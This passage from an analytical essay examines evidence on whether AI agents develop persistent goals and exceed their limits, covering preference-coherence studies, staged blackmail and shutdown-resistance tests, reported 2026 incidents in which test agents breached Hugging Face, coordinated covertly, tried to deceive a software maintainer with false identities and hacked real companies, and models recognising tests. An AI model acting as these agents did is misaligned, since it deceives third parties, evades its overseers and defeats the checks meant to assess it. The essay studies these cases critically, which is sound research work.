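where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

Utility functions described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples showed circular preferences like those of the storage agent. When the researchers asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were generally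 more averse to gaining power by force.

Critics question whether these choices reveal preferences. In the most widely quoted result, GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues later added a neutral option to comparisons of this kind, GPT-4o chose it every time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a question forces a model to choose between two countries and it has no preference, weak associations with the countries' names may decide its answer.

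Another objection is that the preferences become inconsistent when the options change slightly. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this with graded versions of Mazeika's outcomes, and Graham and colleagues report that models at every level of capability often failed. They also cite direct evidence against persistent goals from Trhlik and others, who found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing.

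The preferences may not guide behaviour either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and predicted held-out choices with 94 per cent accuracy. The fit was about as good for a model with 9 billion parameters as for much larger ones, so consistent choices are no longer much evidence of capability. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from these choices described later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

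Mazeika and colleagues appear to have shown that large models give consistent answers to forced choices, even though nobody gave them a ranking to follow. These preferences would count as persistent goals only if they also affected what a model does in unrelated tasks, and there is little sign of that in the later studies.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the matter through failures. If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, they reasoned, its errors should point the same way each time. If it is a "hot mess", its errors should vary from one attempt to the next. They used the standard statistical division

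error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the system's average behaviour is from the target and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a system always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, usually at least 30 times per question. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent.

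The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow it steadily.

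Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, weakens this conclusion because it is the share of error due to variance, which can rise even as behaviour becomes steadier. For example, a small model might have an error of 0.20, of which 0.16 is bias and 0.04 is variance, and a larger model an error of 0.04, split equally between the two. The larger model has half as much variance, so its behaviour is steadier, but its error-incoherence is 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the small model. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data and found the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency, with larger models more consistent.

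Consistent errors don't always indicate a goal. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-specified targets, and they accept that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, bias (consistent error) could come to dominate as models become more capable. Their study therefore measures how reliably models meet assigned targets and provides little evidence about any persistent goals they have.

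Graham and colleagues also ran a test of their own, which tried to exclude other reasons for varying answers. An ambiguous question can produce different answers from a perfectly consistent model, and so can a question on which it has no preference. They wrote 175 short questions that were clear and either serious or had an obviously desirable answer, and asked each one 20 times. Another language model then sorted the answers into positions that no single person could sincerely hold together. The measure of incoherence was the entropy

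H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where *pₖ* is the share of answers in position *k*. It is 0 if all the answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's recent model Fable, averaged only 0.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of questions, depending on the model. Models that researchers had further trained on narrow sets of examples scored 0.10 to 0.85 higher. One of these, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so some of the bad goals these models appear to have may also be unstable.

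Graham and colleagues designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim to have proved that the leading models are coherent. The test also used single questions without tools, so it couldn't detect the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues found in long tasks. Its results show how stable a model's stated positions are. That stability is necessary for a persistent goal that the model can describe, but far from sufficient.

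### Whether greater capability brings steadier goals

More capable models do seem to pursue assigned goals more steadily when task difficulty stays the same. Larger models make fewer errors and contradict themselves less on most measures, and some recent agents resist pressure that made earlier ones drift. But people give more capable systems longer and harder tasks, and inconsistency grows with length and difficulty. Whether agents become steadier in practice depends on whether their consistency improves faster than their tasks get longer and harder. The measurements aren't enough to settle this, partly because the most detailed results on long tasks come from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and developers have since trained their models on many more such tasks.

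The evidence that capability brings persistent goals is weaker. It consists mostly of Mazeika's finding that larger models' forced choices are more orderly, and the later work makes it hard to extend that finding to behaviour. This gives some support to people who doubt that useful systems will develop goals of their own. It does less to answer Soares, whose argument needs only a system that pursues its task past every obstacle, including its operators. The museum's agent did its damage without a persistent goal, though having one would make such a system more dangerous.

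Inconsistency between attempts also gives limited protection against that kind of failure. Suppose an agent stops when told to in 95 attempts out of 100, and in the other five finds a way around the instruction and works for days to finish the job. A measure that compares attempts would count much of this as variance, even though the agent pursued its goal steadily in each of those five. If a company ran a million copies, about 50,000 would behave this way. To detect the problem, researchers would have to measure how consistently an agent acts within each attempt, as well as how much the attempts differ.

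## What AI agents have done beyond their instructions

An agent can pursue a goal steadily and still respect every limit people set for it. Researchers have tested whether real agents do this by staging conflicts between a model's task and the wishes of the people in charge. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute also reported that agents had attacked outside organisations or tried to deceive strangers in tests not designed to provoke such behaviour.

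### Staged tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave language models a job handling email at an invented company. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Several leading models threatened to expose the affair in most runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's account as survey material. According to these passages, models from every major developer in the study showed some willingness to do harm when they had enough freedom and met obstacles to their goals. The harms also included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to a death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour by models in ordinary use.

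Schlatter and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would let people switch them off. Partway through a series of questions, each model received a warning that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. A few models resisted often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also asks whether the evidence can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

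In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals, and that AI researchers risk repeating these mistakes.

A related objection to the blackmail test is that its prompts invited the behaviour. The emails present a threat alongside a way to counter it, as a thriller would, and a model trained on human writing may simply continue the story. The shutdown test has no such plot, but the model can't both finish the questions and accept the shutdown, so it may resist because it has misjudged which instruction takes priority. This suggests that clearer instructions would help, though resistance for this reason is still a problem for an operator who wants to switch the system off. Both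 tests show that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this test, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

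Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was hopeless left a request for help in a shared internal system where other agents could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

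The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. OpenAI would have given these flags full marks without checking how the agents got them, but the agents expected a scoring program to read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of them therefore spent days looking for ways around that check.

Some of them looked for clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack on its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran their own programs on the company's servers and downloaded private code between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day.

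### Why the agents did it

OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR examined 100 agents from the hour in which the most agents joined the attack. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

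These figures are rough. METR used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to sort the motives, and did not have time to check the results in detail. But on either account the agents were trying to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, drew a similar conclusion, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

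The agents also helped one another, which is harder to explain as the pursuit of an assigned task. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. One agent that still had a large computing budget hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment, but agreed after other agents urged it to. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they expected to lose little. OpenAI says it trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to agents with separate tasks and no such tool.

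OpenAI traced other habits to training. In May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking other agents to upload it, and agents that found such notes began adding their own. Another agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social network, but the website had no option for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

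This is close to what Soares and the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The training rewarded models for getting past obstacles, and the models did not reliably distinguish a missing tool from a deliberate limit. However, OpenAI found its evidence by searching old records after the breach, and it has not published an experiment in which it retrained the model without those rewards. It therefore can't say how much of the behaviour the rewards caused.

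Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22 per cent of the test (198 of 898). Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

METR read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works towards its next step, and found that they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent justified carrying on by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but found none that did.

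### Similar cases at the AI Security Institute and Anthropic

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, in which each agent had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

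In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

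AISI thinks the agent did this to solve its challenge. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people on the internet. AISI is unsure when the agent understood the people were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

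The rate of nine runs in 43, or 21 per cent, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave like this, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system.

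These models began by roughly following their instructions to attack a target they had reason to think was fictional. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) notes that their behaviour differed once there was evidence that the targets were real. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In the remaining incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour.

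Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate is low partly because the total covers every run in which a model could potentially have reached the internet, whether or not it came near a real company. The share of models that stopped after recognising a real target would be more useful, but one model stopped and one continued, which is too few to estimate it.

### Which features of dangerous agency appeared

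The table compares the three sets of cases with the features of agency discussed earlier. "None reported" means only that the public accounts describe no example.

| Feature | Hugging Face breach | AISI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found new routes when blocked | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since hacking was the task |
| Persisted for a long time | Yes, for days | Yes | Unclear |
| Coordinated with other agents | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, a little | None reported |
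| Continued after recognising a limit | Yes, in most cases | Unclear | One model did and another stopped |
| Deceived people | Rarely | Tried to | Unclear |
| Defied an operator's order to stop | No such order reported | No such order reported | No such order reported |
| Gathered power for later use | Yes, within the test | A little, within the test | None reported |
| Had long-term goals of its own | None reported | None reported | None reported |

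The agents in the Hugging Face breach gathered resources before they knew how they would use them. Of the 100 agents METR examined, 66 expressed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since access to more systems would help with almost any way of cheating. But the agents wanted that access for a test that would end within days, and the records contain no plan to keep it afterwards for an unrelated purpose.

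The agents also did not protect their own operation, which is the first subgoal on Bostrom's list. Several crashed or ended their own runs in experiments for the group. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, because he expects a system to protect itself only as a means to its goal, and these agents had hundreds of others to carry on the work. But people who watch for self-preservation in individual agents could miss a group that keeps pursuing its goal while its members come and go.

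There is little evidence about how agents respond to correction. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and waited, and one told the others that there was nothing more to do there. But OpenAI had already erased one message board on 6 July, and two days later agents built another. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others existed, so the agents weren't defying a decision. However, OpenAI says it had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. The model therefore kept the habit after the board's messages were erased.

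AISI's case comes closest to the museum agent. The project's maintainer said no, and the agent treated the refusal as a difficulty to get around, first by changing its earlier activity and then by considering a new identity. The maintainer had no authority over the agent, so the agent was not resisting its operator. If it believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise, its behaviour may have been closer to bluffing in a game, so it matters a great deal when the agent realised that the people were real.

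### Whether the agents went rogue

News reports described the agents as rogue. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) refers to OpenAI's "rogue models", and Scientific American's headline *AI agents went rogue again* applies the word to AISI's case. Thickstun, discussing the Pilates booking, had already cautioned against using the label so freely.

"Rogue" can mean that nobody is in control, or it can mean disloyal, like a spy who has started working for himself. OpenAI's agents were rogue in the first sense. They attacked another company for about three days, and OpenAI found out a week later. There is no good evidence that they were rogue in the second sense, because nearly everything they did was meant to get agents through a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned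 with the goals of their assigned tasks", which fits because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, while the agents were only trying to get the score.

It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face breach was a publicity stunt, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part in it, and METR, which took no payment for its investigation, examined about 1,300 of the agents' records.

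Much evidence supports one reading of these events, that the agents pursued assigned tasks in misdirected ways and poor containment let them do damage. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and switched off its filters. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity, but they saw no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, it also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when run with the instructions and software it supplies to customers.

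The other reading is that the events were a real step towards losing control of AI. AISI takes something like this view, while urging caution. It writes that the incident "indicates a direction of travel that warrants immediate attention", and points out that in several cases the agent failed only because an alert person stopped it. Schneier's imagined airline hack also seems less far-fetched now that agents have broken into a company to pass a test.

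I think the first reading is right about the agents' motives, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because Soares's argument doesn't depend on agents having secret ambitions. Some of these agents kept going even though they knew they had exceeded their limits. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The agents had several features of dangerous agency but lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face but would not have changed what the agents were trying to do.

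The reports contain no evidence that an agent sought control over people or had goals that outlasted its test. The second reading is therefore too strong if it means that these cases were early attempts to seize power. The reports also do not show how the same models behave in ordinary work, since AISI and OpenAI had both removed safeguards. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

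### What evidence would separate the two readings

Researchers could rerun the same models, changing one condition at a time. If the attacks disappear once the tasks are solvable and the limits are explicit, bad test design explains most of what happened. AISI's runs count somewhat against that explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports it, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Researchers could also test whether the reduction holds when an agent has worked for days on a task it can't complete.

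Seeing how an agent responds to a direct order to stop would be even more informative. None of the public reports describes an agent receiving such an order from a person. Researchers could run the test suggested earlier, in which agents receive orders to stop during long jobs, in a sealed copy of the internet. Unlike the staged shutdown test, this would put the agents in the conditions that produced the real incidents.

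To test for power-seeking, researchers could let an agent find credentials that are useless for its current task and then give it an unrelated task. An agent whose only goal is to finish its assignment has no reason to save the credentials. If it stored them where a later run could find them, without being told to, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

Training records could reveal where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. If the behaviour appears only after training that rewarded cheating, developers may be able to remove it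 by correcting those rewards. But if it returns after the correction, models may be learning from long and difficult work to treat limits as obstacles, as Soares expects.

Outsiders haven't yet had that access. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it was still analysing both its own incidents and AISI's.

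## Whether dangerous agency can be predicted

OpenAI could explain much of what its agents did at Hugging Face, but only afterwards. Some people conclude from surprises like this that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and others that nobody knows enough to predict one. They are often answering different questions: whether a system will be a dangerous agent at all, when that will happen, or what the system will then do. It is possible to answer one of these without the others, just as a seismologist can be sure that a fault will slip again without knowing the year or which buildings will fall.

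### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, concludes that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it a superhuman player. But they still knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident of the result than of any particular move. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he couldn't write a story about a mind much greater than his own.

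Arbital compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. An opponent assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably better than she realized if Deep Blue plays it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

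*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the point about Deep Blue into a proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any human, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. However, the proof shows only that a person can't predict every decision. She might still predict a particular one, such as whether the system will accept a shutdown, just as a weak chess player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts of such a system could do better than chance.

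How surprising a system can be also depends on the domain it acts in. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that even a superintelligence asked to make paperclips would mostly use recognisable methods, such as buying good equipment and building factories near their materials. That is plausible for paperclips, which people understand well, but less plausible for human psychology or computer security, where people keep finding unexpected weaknesses.

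Vingean uncertainty is uncertainty about what a system will do, and it usually takes the system's goal as given. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written the rule by which it scored positions. Nobody writes a language model's goals in that way. A pessimist who compares AI to a chess opponent whose moves are unpredictable but whose victory is certain therefore still has to show that the AI's goals would conflict with ours. Arbital's answer is that people can sometimes be surer of a system's intermediate strategies than of its goals. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. But that doesn't answer Grace and Thorstad, who doubt that useful AI systems would pursue power however much that harmed people.

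### Finding out from behaviour

If an agent is anything whose behavior people can predict well by taking the intentional stance, they may learn that a system is a dangerous agent only after it has started to behave like one. Yampolskiy cites a related result in computer science, Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a certain way, such as producing a particular output.

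The theorem covers all possible programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular one. If a scaffold stops its model after 200 steps, an engineer can be certain that the scaffold won't run a 201st. Nobody can yet establish with that certainty what a neural network will aim for, but researchers are trying to learn more by studying the computations inside it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding the weakness that will break it next month.

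Until that works reliably, people may find out late, but the delay doesn't make the danger more or less likely. Finding out late matters little if the first signs are small, like the cancelled Pilates booking, but a great deal if the first sign is a disaster. Signs can also be missed if no one is looking for them. OpenAI's records contained its agents' messages for 11 days before the company noticed suspicious activity.

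### Abilities that appear suddenly

Forecasts of when AI will become dangerous usually extrapolate from a trend, a method that fails if abilities appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did little better than guessing and much larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results alone would not have predicted it.

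Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. A researcher who marked each digit separately would see steady progress.

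People who measure the right thing can better predict when new abilities will appear, but sudden jumps can still do harm. A break-in that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that on certain tasks models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when they were given partial credit. Forecasters can watch for such a threshold, but they may not know where it is until some model has crossed it.

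These papers measure what models can do, but dangerous agency also requires a tendency to exceed limits. There is much less evidence on whether tendencies change smoothly, and the reward hacking studies that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that they sometimes don't.

### Goals in new situations

To predict whether a system will be dangerous, people need to know what it will pursue in situations its training didn't cover. Suppose developers trained the museum's agent on a thousand transfers that nobody interrupted. "Finish the transfer" and "finish the transfer unless someone objects" would have earned the same reward every time, so the rewards can't show which of the two the agent learned. The developers could add interruptions, but the same problem would remain for any situation they hadn't thought of.

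Amodei describes a case that surprised Anthropic. Its researchers told a Claude model not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. The model cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments. According to Amodei, the model had decided it was a "bad person", and permission to cheat removed its reason for thinking so.

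That explanation goes beyond what the researchers could observe, but the experiment shows that a small change in instructions can alter how a model applies what it learned to unrelated situations. Few people would have guessed that allowing a model to cheat would make it behave better elsewhere. The remedy was easy to apply once the researchers had found the problem. Amodei worries about the problems they won't find in time, because training involves so many environments and incentives that it probably creates many like this one.

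### Models that recognise tests

Developers test a system before release to find such problems, but the tests are less informative if the system can tell them from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it served a practical purpose or measured performance. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

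In 2025, Needham and others had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts and questions differ. Li and colleagues found that the choice of transcripts matters a good deal, since models of every family tended to judge conversations involving Claude as more realistic.

Researchers also count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training in 2025. Anthropic said it did not publish full results from its blackmail scenarios and similar tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them too often for the results to be trustworthy (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, according to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found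 remarks about being tested in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5.

The lower figure could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned fewer of the ones it recognised. How often a model recognises tests and how often it mentions them can differ widely. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being in a test about 21 per cent of the time, but could pick the test out of a pair of transcripts 79 per cent of the time. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 was also sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

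A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the effects measured so far are modest. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being in a test. According to passages from Anthropic's report quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but most other results changed little. The increase is ambiguous, because noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how the model recognises misuse in real conversations. Anthropic found modest effects for Opus 4.8 too, though it called the trend worth watching.

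A hypothetical example shows how much a larger effect would matter. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent, so the developer has learned very little, though she has no more reason to worry than before the test.

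OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show this problem in practice. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This may well be a real improvement, and in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a passage added six days after release, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so researchers who read it may miss more misbehaviour.

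### Many agents together

Testing one agent may also reveal little about how thousands will behave. Suppose one agent in 10,000 responds to a hopeless task by asking other agents for help. In 1,000 separate tests, researchers would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing this. If a company ran 20,000 agents at once, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that at least one would do it. If other agents tend to answer such requests, this rare behaviour becomes common in the group. Something like this happened before the Hugging Face breach, which began with one agent's request for help.

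Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who hold that complex AI agents show some behaviours only when they interact with the world and with one another. This makes it harder to predict both whether a group will be dangerous and what it will do. Amodei adds that copies of a model, and even models from different companies, may fail in the same way because their developers use similar training methods. People therefore can't count on well-behaved agents to restrain the others. But researchers can test groups as well as individuals, and they can now learn some of what to look for from OpenAI's records.

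### Amodei's middle position

Amodei is concerned mainly because he considers AI systems unpredictable. He rejects the view that training them to follow instructions keeps them from becoming dangerous. Training has already produced unwanted deception, blackmail and cheating, and he compares the process to growing something rather than building it.

Amodei also rejects the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. The usual argument, based on instrumental convergence, is that a system trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and so will seek it. Amodei thinks this argument is vague and has many hidden assumptions, and that some people mistake it for a proof. One assumption is that a system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's research suggests instead that models pick up many humanlike motivations and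 personalities from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these. He therefore denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

His own argument does not depend on a particular account of how AI would come to seek power. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might take a moral idea to a monstrous conclusion, imitate a rebellious machine from science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. As models become more capable, they could go from harming individuals to threatening humanity.

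This argument is more robust than one that depends on a single route to disaster, but it leaves the size of the risk open. If one strange behaviour in 100 is persistent and one in 100 of those is destructive, then one in 10,000 is both. Whether that is alarming depends on how many strange behaviours there are and how many of them developers catch before a model becomes powerful. Amodei calls the probability measurable but doesn't measure it. His reasons for distrusting reasoning about how training generalises also apply to his hope that teaching a model good character will carry over to new situations, and he admits that nobody can be sure it will.

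### What people have predicted well

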